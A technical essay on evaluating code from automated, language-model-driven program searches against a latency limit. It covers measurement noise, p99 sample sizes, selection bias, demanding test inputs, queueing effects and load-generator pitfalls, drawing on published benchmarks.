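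Some programs therefore repair failed candidates straight away. The system in *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025) stops code that exceeds 60 seconds or 1,024 MB of memory. If the code fails with an error, a language model tries to repair it a set number of times, and the candidate receives the worst possible score only if those attempts fail. *ATLAS* (2026) uses fixed rules to sort failures by cause. It separates candidates that crash from those that run but violate the problem's constraints, and it tells the model to fix the second kind by correcting the logic that builds the solution. Latency violations would need a similar category, because an instruction to fix a crash or a wrong answer would direct the model to the wrong problem.

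Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, because they may contain useful ideas. Their best example is the reordering program that timed out after 600 seconds. When they added automatic repair to OpenEvolve, the repaired version became the best program of its run. In transaction scheduling, repairing a syntax error led to a final score 1.1 times as high. These two cases support repairing failed candidates, but they don't show whether a graded score works better than a gate. Testing that would require running the same search several times with each rule.

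The spot-instance study suggests that a gate can still leave a search with some direction. When the researchers extended the task to several cloud regions, some early candidates missed their deadlines, and later ones were more conservative about the time remaining. The best policy, from round 63, checked both whether a job was on schedule and how close its deadline was. The compression task is weaker evidence because the search needed only a small reduction and achieved it just by adjusting existing settings. The hand-written starting program used 2.64 bits per number, and the limit was 2.5.

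Too much feedback can make the search less effective. Cheng and colleagues also varied how much the evaluator reported about each spot-instance policy. The search reduced costs by 7.7% with only the total cost, by 13.0% with the five worst cases added, and by 10.2% with a detailed breakdown of every case. The researchers attribute the smaller reduction with the detailed breakdown to overfitting. For the shop, this would mean reporting the overall latency and the few slowest kinds of request, rather than the time of every request.

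### Keeping the best trade-offs

Another approach keeps the measures separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. A, B and C are on the front because each has higher quality or lower latency than each of the others. A function with a quality of 0.70 and a latency of 180 ms is not on the front, because A has the same quality and is faster.

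The front is useful when the shop isn't sure of its limit. The shop can switch to B, which it already has, if it later allows 150 ms, or to A if it tightens the limit to 90 ms. The front also shows how much quality the shop gives up to meet the limit. Moving from C to B would improve quality by 0.04 but add 32 ms, and the shop can decide whether the improvement is worth more hardware.

However, the front usually contains several candidates, so the shop still has to apply its limit afterwards. The search may also spend much of its effort on unusable candidates, such as a function with excellent rankings that takes ten seconds. The front also grows quickly as measures are added. Among 100 candidates with random, unrelated values, about 5 are on the front with two measures and about 14 with three. If the shop added memory, cost and start-up time, the front would exclude few candidates and give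 the search little guidance. The shop can reduce the wasted effort by admitting only candidates below a generous maximum, say 200 ms, and can limit the front's growth by using few measures.

A search program described as using Pareto selection may not be comparing quality with latency. According to Cheng and colleagues, GEPA builds its Pareto front from results on individual test cases. It keeps candidates that score best on at least one test case, then drops any that the others make redundant. This preserves programs that do well on unusual inputs, but if each result is a weighted sum of quality and speed, the weights still determine the tradeoff between them.

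Cheng and colleagues suggest that a future system could help users who cannot state their weights by showing them pairs of solutions, such as a faster one and a fairer one, and inferring the weights from their choices. This might have helped with expert placement, where the researchers had no fixed limit in mind. The shop doesn't need it because it already knows its limit.

### Scores based on a hardware limit

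Some benchmarks score speed against what the hardware could do at best. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, collected 235 problems in which a model or agent has to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The researchers, who work at the chip maker NVIDIA, calculate a minimum running time for each problem, which they call the "speed of light" or SOL:

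*T*SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second).

A processor can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the minimum running time. One example has to move about 126 MB, which takes 0.016 ms at the processor's 8 terabytes per second. The calculations take 0.06 ms even at full speed, so the minimum is 0.06 ms.

The SOL score places a kernel's running time *T*k between this minimum and the time *T*b of a baseline program:

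*S* = (*T*b − *T*SOL) / ((*T*k − *T*SOL) + (*T*b − *T*SOL)).

A kernel's SOL score is 0.5 if it is as fast as the baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. The score approaches zero as the kernel gets slower, and an incorrect kernel scores exactly zero.

The scale contains no latency target. Suppose the target is 100 ms for two unrelated programs, with these illustrative times:

| Program | Hardware limit | Baseline | Measured time | SOL score | Meets 100 ms |
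|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120 ms | 200 ms | 125 ms | 0.94 | No |
| Y | 5 ms | 20 ms | 80 ms | 0.17 | Yes |

X runs almost as fast as the hardware allows but is still too slow to meet its target. Y meets its target even though it takes four times as long as its baseline. The score also excludes the time a request spends waiting.

The same code can get a different score later, because Lin, Modi and colleagues may replace the baselines as better kernels appear. Their agent's kernels had a median score of 0.732 when measured against ordinary PyTorch code. The researchers plan to use these kernels as future baselines, and each would then score 0.5 at the same speed. The current baselines are not public, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

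Lin, Modi and colleagues support the score by showing that it correlates at 0.98 with *f*, the share of the gap between baseline and hardware limit that a kernel closes, while plain speed-up correlates at only 0.81. The high figure is mostly a result of algebra, since the formula simplifies to *S* = 1/(2 − *f*) and the score must therefore rise with *f*. The comparison does show that speed-up alone can mislead, because a kernel can be ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

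For someone with a latency target, the hardware limit is more useful than the score. X's limit of 120 ms is above its 100 ms target, so no amount of searching should produce a program that meets the target on that machine, and the team has to change the hardware, the task or the target. The calculation falls slightly short of a proof because it uses only the sizes of the data and can miss shortcuts that depend on the values. A limit below the target is even less informative, because heat and power restrictions can keep a processor from reaching its peak speed. The method also suits array calculations much better than the shop's ranking function, whose running time depends on memory access patterns and repeated listings that an operation count does not capture.

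## Measuring latency so that a pass can be trusted

Candidate C's p99 latency of 98 ms is just within the limit, so the shop has to find out how much its measurements vary, and why, before it can accept C.

### Why the same code gives different times

Because programs are often slower just after they start, most evaluators run them several times before starting the clock, which engineers call warm-up.

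Caches, which are small, fast memories close to the processor that hold recently used data, have a similar effect. If an evaluator repeatedly times the function on the same list of 5,000 products, the list may stay in the cache, making the function look faster than it would on a live server, where each request involves a new list.

Processors also change their clock speed as they heat up and cool down. Other programs compete for processor time and memory access, and the operating system can interrupt the function at any moment to run one of them.

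Many of these effects vary from run to run, so repeating the test reveals them. But memory layout (where a program's code and data sit in memory) can stay the same as long as the set-up does. It then shifts every measurement in the same direction, and averaging more runs doesn't remove the error.

### Harmless changes that alter the result

Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) gave the classic demonstration in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* They compiled 12 standard C programs at optimisation level O3 and at the lower level O2 to test whether O3 made them run faster. They divided the O2 running time by the O3 running time, so a ratio above 1 meant that O3 was faster. Then they repeated the comparison with changes to the set-up that should have made no difference.

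One change was to the link order, the order in which a build tool joins the compiled pieces into a program. Across 33 link orders, the ratio for the program perlbench ranged from 0.92 to 1.10. The other change was to the length of the environment variables, text settings that the operating system passes to every program. When the researchers lengthened a variable that the programs did not use, the ratio for the program lbm varied between 0.88 and 1.09, so O3 seemed to make lbm anywhere from 12% slower to 9% faster depending on the variable's length.

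The operating system loads the environment variables into memory before the program's working data. Longer variables move that data to different addresses, and the processor handles some alignments faster than others. When the researchers fixed the starting address, the length of the variables no longer affected speed for any program except perlbench, which also copies the variables into another part of its memory.

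The researchers ran each set-up five times, but this did not reveal the problem, because the times agreed closely even where the conclusion about O3 was wrong. Averaging over all 12 programs did not solve it either, since the average ratio still varied by 7% across 66 set-ups. Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend varying the set-up at random instead. Over 484 combinations of link order and environment size, perlbench's ratio averaged 1.007 ± 0.003, so O3 makes the program less than 1% faster.

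The examples above are among the most extreme, and the processors are old. For a typical program, the highest and lowest ratios differed by 0.01 to 0.02 on the newer processor and by 0.04 to 0.08 on the older one. A shift of that size would not matter for candidate A, at 80 ms, but it could determine whether C passes.

The shop can vary part of the memory layout by restarting the server process before each test. Some versions of Linux place a program's working data at a random address each time it starts, so ten thousand requests to one running process would all share a single starting address. Mytkowicz and colleagues switched this feature off to make their experiments repeatable.

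### Noise and the size of the difference

Noise matters more when the evaluator has to detect a smaller difference. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, the benchmarks in which agents speed up existing repositories. Each task comes with a reference solution that is supposed to make the program faster. The researchers reran all 740 reference solutions three times on each of four types of Google cloud machine and checked whether they still met the benchmark's rule for a valid speed-up.

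| Benchmark | Tasks | Valid in all 12 reruns | Median change in running time | Median standard deviation between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 | −54.2% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 | −56.0% | 2.4 points |

SWE-Perf had the least noise but the worst result, because its typical reference solution hardly changed the running time. Requiring 12 valid reruns out of 12 is also demanding, since a solution with an independent 95% chance of passing each rerun would pass all of them only 54% of the time. GSO's rule is strict too, normally requiring a speed-up of at least 1.2 times on every selected test. In 91 of GSO's 102 tasks, the reference solution was faster than the original program in every rerun, though not necessarily by 1.2 times.

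For a latency target, the difference that matters is between the measured latency and the limit. If the shop's measurements vary by about 3 ms, A is safe with 20 ms to spare, but C's margin of 2 ms is smaller than the variation.

The shop can measure its noise by timing one program as if it were two versions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accelerate Bench*, a benchmark in which agents speed up 32 scientific applications. They compared each unmodified program with its own baseline time, so the speed-up should have been exactly 1. The measured values had a median of 0.999 but ranged from 0.923 to 1.017. At the low end, a program took about 8% longer than its baseline, although its code had not changed.

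### Benchmarks that cannot separate fast code from slow

A benchmark with too much noise or tests that are too easy may not detect a difference between fast and slow code. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in four benchmarks of small Python functions. Each task has a standard solution and another that is supposed to be faster. If a benchmark doesn't measure a difference between the two, it is unlikely to show whether a model's code is fast.

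The researchers reject single runs because the running time of identical code varies from run to run, even on the same hardware. They follow a common recommendation to run each version at least 30 times, but two of the four benchmarks time each solution only once. In one task from the Mercury benchmark, the "faster" solution differs only in the order in which it checks some conditions. Thirty runs of each solution showed no significant difference in running time.

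Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times for each of 1,538 tasks, on a desktop computer with no other programs running. They compared the run times with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all 60 run times for a task and checks whether one solution's tend to be lower. A few very slow runs affect this test much less than they affect an average.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per solution in the original benchmark | Tasks where the "faster" solution was significantly faster |
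|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 1 | 56 (5.6%) |
| Enamel | 164 | 6 | 11 (6.7%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 5 | 16 (13.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | 1 | 11 (4.3%) |
| Total | 1,538 | | 94 (6.1%) |

If all 1,538 pairs were equally fast, a test with a 5% error rate would still produce about 77 significant results by chance. The researchers also used Cliff's delta to measure how consistent the differences were. It compares every run of one version with every run of the other, then subtracts the share of comparisons in which the first version is slower from the share in which it is faster. In 92 of the 94 tasks, it was above 0.474, the usual threshold for a large effect. Only about one task would reach that level by chance if the pairs were equally fast and the runs were independent.

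Noise only partly explains why the other 1,444 tasks showed no significant gain. Two of the researchers compared the solutions for 308 of them by hand. They found no meaningful change in 99, including 15 where the two solutions were identical. The other 209 had a better algorithm or data structure, but the tests were too easy to show the benefit. One task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The faster solution needs on the order of *n*² steps instead of *n*³, but the longest list in the tests has six numbers. The shop's unit tests have the same weakness because they use at most 50 products.

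Le and colleagues then had two language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 of these tasks. One model's tests revealed a significant gain in 24% of the tasks, and the other's in 25%. For generated code, the original tests showed Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to be significantly faster than the standard ones in 150 of the 1,538 tasks. With the new tests, that number rose to 680 or 698, depending on which model wrote them. Thirty runs of the original tests, which used small inputs, had missed most of these differences.

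Some of the tasks outside the 6.1% may have had no real improvement for noise or weak tests to hide. EffiBench supplied almost two thirds of the tasks, and its "faster" solutions came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. The researchers also counted a task as non-significant if the "faster" solution timed out or failed tests that the standard one passed. They tested only for improvement, so the non-significant group also includes any "faster" solutions that were actually slower.

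### A careful protocol and the limits of its average

SOL-ExecBench, which scores GPU kernels against a hardware limit, controls many of these sources of noise. Lin and colleagues time each kernel in three trials and report the mean.

| Step | Source of variation |
|---|---|
| 10 untimed runs at the start of each trial | Warm-up |
| 50 timed runs in each trial | Differences between runs |
| Clear the level-2 cache before every timed run | Data left over from the previous run |
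| Copy the inputs to new memory addresses before every timed run | Reuse of earlier results |
| Time one kernel at a time on each processor | Competition from other kernels |
| Lock the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz | Changes in clock speed |

This protocol suits kernel comparisons, which need the same conditions for every kernel. A test of a latency target has to reproduce production conditions, including any changes in clock speed.

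The mean also hides slow requests. If 147 of the 150 timed runs took 60 ms and three took 400 ms (illustrative numbers), the mean would be 66.8 ms, but the p99 latency would be 400 ms.

Keeping all 150 times instead of only their mean would reveal the three slow runs, but 150 runs are too few to check a p99 limit reliably. If 1% of runs are slow, the chance that 150 independent runs include no slow ones is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%.

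### How many requests a p99 claim needs

Consider a borderline candidate with exactly 1% late requests. The chance that *n* independent requests are all on time is 0.99ⁿ, and the shop needs this to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The shop therefore needs 299 requests. If none of them is late, it can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of all requests meet the limit, because a candidate that breaks the limit would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The same calculation gives 2,995 requests for the p99.9 limit.

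A test that allows no late requests can reject good candidates. A function with 0.5% late requests easily meets the target, but it would pass the 299-request test only 22% of the time. A longer test can allow some late requests and still give the same level of confidence.

| Late requests allowed | Independent requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

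With 12,000 requests, which is one minute of the shop's traffic, the test can allow about 100 late responses. The function that responds late to 0.5% of requests would have about 60 and would almost always pass.

These numbers hold only if one late request does not make another more likely, which is rarely true under load. Suppose the server stalls every 20 seconds and each stall makes 60 consecutive requests late. At 200 requests a second, 60 in every 4,000 are late, or 1.5%, so the server breaks the target. If late requests were spread at random, a test of 299 requests would include none of them only about 1% of the time. But 299 consecutive requests take 1.5 seconds, and a test that short has a 91% chance of falling between two stalls.

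The shop therefore needs a test long enough to include many stalls, and the number of stalls matters more than the number of requests. A ten-minute test has 120,000 requests but only 30 stalls, and it could still miss problems that occur once an hour.

The safest approach is to treat each complete test run as one observation, but pass-or-fail results from a few runs prove little. If five independent runs all pass, the shop can claim with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of runs would pass (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To claim with the same confidence that at least 95% would pass, it would need 59 passes in a row. The measured latencies contain more information than the pass-or-fail results, because five passes near 80 ms are much stronger evidence than five near 99 ms.

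### Why a search turns up lucky measurements

A single test at 95% confidence is usually right about a single candidate, but a search tests many. Suppose each candidate that breaks the limit has a 5% chance of a false pass. Among 100 such candidates, the expected number of false passes is five, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The search is also likely to choose a candidate that falsely passes the latency limit, because slower candidates often rank higher and can outrank every candidate that really meets the limit.

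A second independent test reduces the expected number of false passes to 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, and the chance of at least one to about 22%. A third reduces the expected number to about 0.01. For the tests to be independent, the shop has to use new requests, restart the server and test at a different time. If a favourable memory layout or an easy set of requests caused a false pass, repeating the test under the same conditions would probably produce another.

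Choosing the candidate with the lowest measured latency also biases that measurement downward, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose 16 candidates all have a true p99 latency of 103 ms, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 ms. The lowest of the 16 measurements is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the true value, or 97.7 ms. All 16 candidates break the limit, but the one chosen usually appears to meet it.

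Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in searches that keep a change whenever it scores better. Language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, and each search reused the same test questions. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 separate questions when the search used 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points above it when the search used 256. Measuring the improvement on 64 questions that the search had never used removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

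This experiment measured the accuracy of answers, so the size of the effect may be different for latency. It also suggests that retests may not improve the search itself. In one variant, the search chose a new version using half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. These searches ended 1.6 points lower on average than those without the second check, a difference within the margin of error. Each decision used fewer questions, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the check. The case for retesting is stronger at the end of the search, when the shop decides whether to accept a candidate and what latency to report.

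*Accelerate Bench* lets agents run a public test as often as they like, but counts only a separate program's timings of the final version, which include inputs the agents have not seen. When Liu and colleagues scored the same programs again, an agent's overall score still changed by about 1.5 points out of 100. They therefore warn against using one run to rank agents that are a few points apart.

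### Screening, retesting and reporting

The shop cannot run a long test on every candidate, but it needs to run one on the code it accepts. It can divide the testing as follows (all numbers are illustrative).

1. Give every correct candidate a 15-second load test, which covers 3,000 requests. Reject only those with a p99 latency above 120 ms, because noise can also make a good candidate look slow.
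2. Test the function currently in production during every session. Its code has not changed, so if its latency is well outside the usual range, something has disturbed the machine and the session's results are unreliable.
3. Take the five remaining candidates with the best rankings and run the full ten-minute test five times on each. Use new requests and restart the server for every run. Alternate between candidates, so that a slow period on the machine doesn't affect only one of them.
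4. Judge the candidates by these new runs alone. The screening results helped to select the leaders and are therefore likely to flatter them.
5. Report an interval along with the average.

For 100 candidates, the screening takes 25 minutes and the retests take just over four hours. Running five full tests on every candidate would take more than three days.

The shop should fix the number of runs in advance. If it retests a failing candidate until it passes, a 5% chance of a false pass grows to 23% over five attempts.

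Suppose A and C are among the leaders. Because the target applies to every one-minute window, the shop records the p99 latency of the slowest minute in each run.

| Candidate | Five runs | Average | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78, 81, 80, 83, 79 ms | 80.2 ms | 77.8 to 82.6 ms | 74.4 to 86.0 ms |
| C | 96, 99, 98, 101, 97 ms | 98.2 ms | 95.8 to 100.6 ms | 92.4 to 104.0 ms |

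The interval for the average is the mean ± 2.78 × *s*/√5, where *s* is the standard deviation of the five runs (1.9 ms for both candidates) and 2.78 is the standard multiplier for five observations. The interval for the next run is wider because it also includes the variation of a single run, so *s* × √(1 + 1/5) replaces *s*/√5. Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed.

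For this decision, the interval for the next run is more useful, because the limit has to hold on every run, not just on average. A stays well below 100 ms. C's average is within the limit, but one of its five runs exceeded it, and its next run could plausibly take up to 104 ms. The shop should therefore accept A, although C ranks products better, or continue the search from C until it finds a version several milliseconds faster.

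## Choosing inputs and load that expose a violation

Candidate C came close to the limit in tests with the shop's mix of lists at 200 requests a second. With short lists or too little load, even a much slower candidate would pass every run.

### Why correctness tests miss slow code

A correctness test has to cover unusual cases, such as an empty list or a tie between two products, and a short input is usually enough for that. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, a benchmark for the speed of generated code, give this as the reason such tests barely distinguish fast solutions from slow ones. Test inputs also tend to be typical. If the shop takes 100 requests at random from its records, there is a 61% chance that none has a long list (0.995¹⁰⁰). A test program usually makes one call at a time, so no request waits behind another.

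The next table shows performance problems that can go unnoticed with short inputs. Its figures are based on illustrative times of 20 nanoseconds to compare two products, 100 nanoseconds to find one in a lookup table, and half a millisecond for a database query.

| Products | Comparing every pair | Lookup table | One database query per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 ms | 0.01 ms | 50 ms |
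| 1,000 | 10 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.5 s |
| 10,000 | 1 s | 1 ms | 5 s |
| 100,000 | 100 s | 10 ms | 50 s |

All three versions finish within 100 ms for 100 products, but only the one that uses a lookup table does for 100,000. Comparing every pair takes a million times as long when the list is a thousand times as long.

The last column shows a common mistake called the N+1 query problem. The code fetches a list with one query, then loops over it and sends another query for each row, for example to look up a price. Unit tests often hide the problem further by replacing the database with an in-memory substitute. If the substitute answers in 10 microseconds, 100 products take only 1 ms.

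The shop's growth limit would not catch this mistake either, because ten times as many products take only ten times as long, and the limit allows a factor of 20. The evaluator can count the queries instead. Code that fetches all the prices at once sends the same number of queries for any list, so a count that rises with the length of the list reveals the problem even when the substitute database is fast.

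### Inputs that make the code work hard

A larger input does not always take longer to process. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, give the example of a function that checks whether a number is prime by trying possible divisors in turn. The function rejects any even number above 2 after one division, however large it is, and half of all whole numbers are even. But a prime close to a trillion takes about a million divisions.

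The ranking function can have the same weakness. Suppose a version compares each product only with the distinct products it has already kept. A list of 5,000 distinct products needs all 12.5 million comparisons and takes 250 ms. If the list has 50 products repeated 100 times each, the function makes at most 250,000 comparisons and takes 5 ms. A test with long but repetitive lists would miss the violation.

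Liu and colleagues built EvalPerf, a benchmark with demanding inputs. Very large inputs would not fit into a language model's prompt or answer, so they had a model write a short program that generates inputs of any requested scale. They doubled the scale until an input made at least one correct solution exceed 20 seconds or 16 GB of memory. They then dropped problems that needed little computation or whose solutions all ran at similar speeds, which left 121 of the original 563.

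This stopping rule suits a benchmark that compares solutions, but it means the slowest solution determines how large the inputs become. The shop should test lists up to the longest it expects to serve. If a candidate times out on any of them, the shop should count that as a violation rather than shorten the list.

COFFE also checks that the generated inputs are valid. A model first writes assertions about the input, such as its type and permitted length, and then writes code that builds large inputs. The system rejects inputs that break an assertion. If one assertion causes many rejections, a model checks whether the assertion or the inputs are wrong. About 99% of the resulting tests were correct. The tests also separated solutions better than the original tests did, though only slightly for complete programs. Among solutions by Llama 3.1, the standard deviation as a share of the mean rose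 from 19% to 27% for single functions and from 16% to 18% for complete programs.

COFFE compares solutions by counting processor instructions. The count varied by no more than 0.005% between runs, while running time varied by 2% to 6%. Instruction counts are therefore a good way to compare algorithms, but they don't include time spent waiting. A function that sends a database query for every product executes few instructions while it waits for the results, so it could have a low count and a very high latency.

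Some newer systems make the inputs harder in each round. *TRACE* (2026), which measures the speed of code that models translate between programming languages, gives the model some input generators from the previous round and prompts it to write more demanding ones. It keeps an input only if reference programs in C++, Java and Python all run on it without errors and produce the same output. PerfForge, the system in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025), looks for conditions that make a program slow instead of only increasing the size of its input.

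Le and colleagues use one agent to write the tests, another to diagnose the ones that fail, and a third to repair them. In one task, the original tests used strings of at most 10 characters, and the new tests used strings of a million characters. They compared their system with COFFE's generator on the 209 tasks whose improvements the original tests had missed. With GPT-4o, their tests revealed a significant gain in 102 of these tasks, and COFFE's tests did so in one.

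Le and colleagues ran this comparison on their own system, so an independent group should repeat it. Even their tests missed about half of the improvements. In some cases, the agent tested a helper function that the faster version did not contain. The agents also have instructions to repair tests likely to time out, so their inputs, like EvalPerf's, may be limited to those the slower solution can handle.

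Le and colleagues found few significant gains with EvalPerf's original tests and describe the inputs for one task as small nested lists. That is hard to reconcile with inputs that grow until a solution takes 20 seconds. The discrepancy is unexplained, but they and EvalPerf's developers may have run different tests.

Tests on large inputs also need correct answers to check against. The shop can get them by running the slow but correct version, which compares every pair, once on each list outside the timed test.

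### Checking how running time grows

To check how running time grows with input size, the evaluator needs inputs whose size it controls. *ShadowProbe* (2026) looks for functions that certain inputs can make extremely slow, a weakness that attackers can use to overload a service. A model writes a generator that takes a size *n*, and the system rejects or repairs the generator if the inputs it produces do not grow in proportion to *n*. Without this check, slow code could pass because it was tested only on small inputs. The system also has the model write several different generators, since any one may miss the worst case.

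The evaluator can then time the function at two sizes and calculate

*p* = log(*T*₂/*T*₁) / log(*n*₂/*n*₁),

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the running times for inputs of size *n*₁ and *n*₂. A *p* of 1 means that time grows in proportion to size, and a *p* of 2 means that it grows with the square. The result depends on which sizes the evaluator picks. Suppose a function spends 10 microseconds on each product and 20 nanoseconds on each pair (illustrative).

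| Sizes | Running times | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100 | 0.52 ms and 1.10 ms | 1.07 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 20 ms and 60 ms | 1.59 |
| 10,000 and 20,000 | 1.1 s and 4.2 s | 1.93 |
| 50,000 and 100,000 | 25.5 s and 101 s | 1.99 |

At the sizes in a unit test, the function's running time seems to grow in proportion to its input, because work on single products takes up most of the time. The shop therefore has to measure running time on lists up to the longest it expects. It should also use more than two sizes, because running time can jump once when the data no longer fits in the processor's cache, and two measurements on either side of that jump would make the growth look steeper than it is.

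### How waiting time depends on load

Demanding inputs show how long a request takes by itself. How long it waits depends on the load, and a standard queueing model shows how sensitive the waiting time can be. Suppose one worker handles requests in order, and requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ = 200 a second. The time the worker spends on a request, called the service time, is exponentially distributed, so most requests are short and a few take several times the average. If the worker can handle μ requests a second on average, then in the long run

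mean latency = 1/(μ − λ)

p99 latency = ln(100)/(μ − λ) ≈ 4.6 × mean latency.

A version of the ranking function with a mean service time of 4 ms can handle 250 requests a second, so its mean latency is 1/50 of a second, or 20 ms. A version that takes 4.8 ms can handle 208.3 requests a second. The table compares the two (all numbers are illustrative).

| Mean service time | Share of time the worker is busy | p99, timed alone | Mean latency under load | p99 under load |
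|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 80% | 18 ms | 20 ms | 92 ms |
| 4.8 ms | 96% | 22 ms | 120 ms | 553 ms |

Both versions are far below the 100 ms limit when timed alone, but under load the slower one's p99 latency is more than five times the limit. Its service time is only 20% longer, but that cuts the worker's spare capacity from 50 requests a second to 8.3 and raises latency sixfold. By the same formula, the faster version's p99 latency would reach 100 ms if its mean service time rose by less than 2%, to 4.06 ms.

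With the four workers specified in the shop's complete target, the slower version would keep each worker busy only 24% of the time and about 2% of requests would have to wait, so both versions would pass easily.

The average service time is not enough to predict latency, because variation matters as well. For random arrivals at a single worker, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives

mean wait = λ*E*[*S*²] / (2(1 − λ*E*[*S*])),

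where *E*[*S*] is the average service time and *E*[*S*²] is the average of its square. The version that compares every pair has a mean service time of 3.7 ms, which is shorter than 4 ms. But its rare 250 ms requests dominate the squared term, where each counts as much as 10,000 ordinary requests of 2.5 ms. Its mean wait is 126 ms. If its service times were exponentially distributed with the same average, the mean wait would be 11 ms. A load test that sends only ordinary lists, or only lists of average length, would therefore give a far too favourable result.

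The test also has to run long enough for the queue to build up. The queue approaches its long-run behaviour on a time scale of 1/(√μ − √λ)², which is about 0.4 seconds for the 4 ms version and 12 seconds for the 4.8 ms version. A 15-second screening test that starts with an empty queue could therefore measure a p99 latency well below 553 ms.

### Load generators that hide the delay

These formulas assume that requests keep arriving even when the worker has fallen behind. Many load generators, the programs that send test requests, work differently. *LLMRunner* (2026), a tool for testing servers that run language models, can do both. In its open-loop mode, it sends requests at random moments at a chosen average rate. In its closed-loop mode, each of *N* threads sends a request, waits for the answer, pauses and repeats. The rate is then

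*N* / (average response time + average pause),

so it falls whenever the server slows down. *Is Your Load Generator Launching Web Requests in Bunches?* (2018) describes such generators as throttling themselves, and notes that they stop sending altogether once all their threads are waiting.

Suppose the shop tests the 4.8 ms version in a closed loop without pauses. With one thread, no request waits behind another, and the test measures 208 requests a second with a p99 latency of 22 ms. With ten threads, each request waits for nine others, so the p99 latency rises to 90 ms while throughput stays at 208 requests a second. Both results appear to meet the target, although the p99 latency is 553 ms when 200 requests a second arrive independently.

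Engineers call this error coordinated omission, because the generator leaves out requests exactly when they would be slow. *The Cost of Garbage Collection for State Machine Replication* (2024) gives an example with 100 requests a second, where the first 96 take 1 ms each and the last four 250 ms each. A closed-loop generator reports a 95th percentile of 1 ms. But if the server handles one request at a time, the four slow ones keep it busy for a full second, and a request due at the start of the next second waits 0.96 seconds. If the pattern repeats, the server receives 1,096 ms of work every second and never catches up.

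The usual correction is to measure latency from when the generator should have sent the request, not from when it actually did. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) attributes this correction to Gil Tene and advises readers to distrust any closed-loop test without it. YCSB, a common database benchmark, has offered it for years, but users have to turn it on.

The correction adds the missing delay to the results but does not put the missing load on the server. If the generator holds back 60 requests, the server never has to keep them in memory or switch between them. An open loop also tests how the server handles this load, as long as the loop stays open. *LLMRunner*, for example, lets users cap the number of unanswered requests, and a generator that reaches its cap has to hold requests back too. The shop should set the cap high and count every request it delays as a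 miss.

A closed loop is the right choice when the real clients, such as ten batch jobs, also wait for each answer before they continue. Web customers come closer to an open loop because there are so many of them. If 1,000 customers each pause for five seconds between requests, they send about 200 requests a second. If latency rises to one second, they still send about 167 a second.

The load generator itself can also be slow. *Tell-Tale Tail Latencies* (Fruth, Scherzinger and colleagues, 2021) shows that database benchmarks written in Java can substantially distort the slowest response times they report. The shop can check for this by sending the same load to a dummy server that answers at once. Any delay in those results comes from the generator or the network.

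### How varied the test conditions must be

Evaluators often replay traces, which are recordings of real conditions, because they contain patterns that nobody would think to generate. In a study of spot instances, Cheng and colleagues tested how many traces a search needs. Each trace showed when these cheap machines were available. They set aside 70% of the traces for testing, then ran the search once with all the remaining traces and once with only 3% of those.

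Both papers state in their main text that evaluating policies on a single pattern of availability made them worse on unseen workloads. But in the appendix to the December paper, Cheng and colleagues report that the savings curves had similar shapes with 3% of the training traces and with all of them, and that the evolved policy and the two existing ones ranked in the same order. Neither paper quantifies the loss.

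Both statements could be true, since a policy can save less and keep the same rank. The experiment is weak evidence that more traces help. It does not separate the effect of the number of traces from the effect of their variety, so a small sample that covers every common pattern could work as well as the full set.

The shop has good reason to vary its requests in any case, because a thousand requests from a quiet morning would contain about five long lists and none of the bursts that follow a newsletter. It could select requests by type, including the longest lists, lists without repeats and requests from the busiest minutes. It should also reserve several days of traffic only for testing the final candidates.

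### From a cost model to the real server

When Cheng and colleagues used a search to compress a language model, 200 rounds took about 12 hours because the evaluator had to compress the whole model each time. They therefore recommend evaluating in stages, starting with a quick cost model, then using increasingly detailed simulators, then emulators, which imitate the real environment more closely, and finally the real system. The shop could stage its evaluation like this (times are illustrative).

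| Stage | What it does | Time per candidate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model | Counts comparisons and queries for several list lengths | 1 second | Slow memory access, waiting |
| Simulator | Times the function on its own and calculates the queue | 10 seconds | Workers slowing each other down |
| Short load test | Runs the server with a substitute database | 15 seconds | Slow queries, pauses that occur once a minute |
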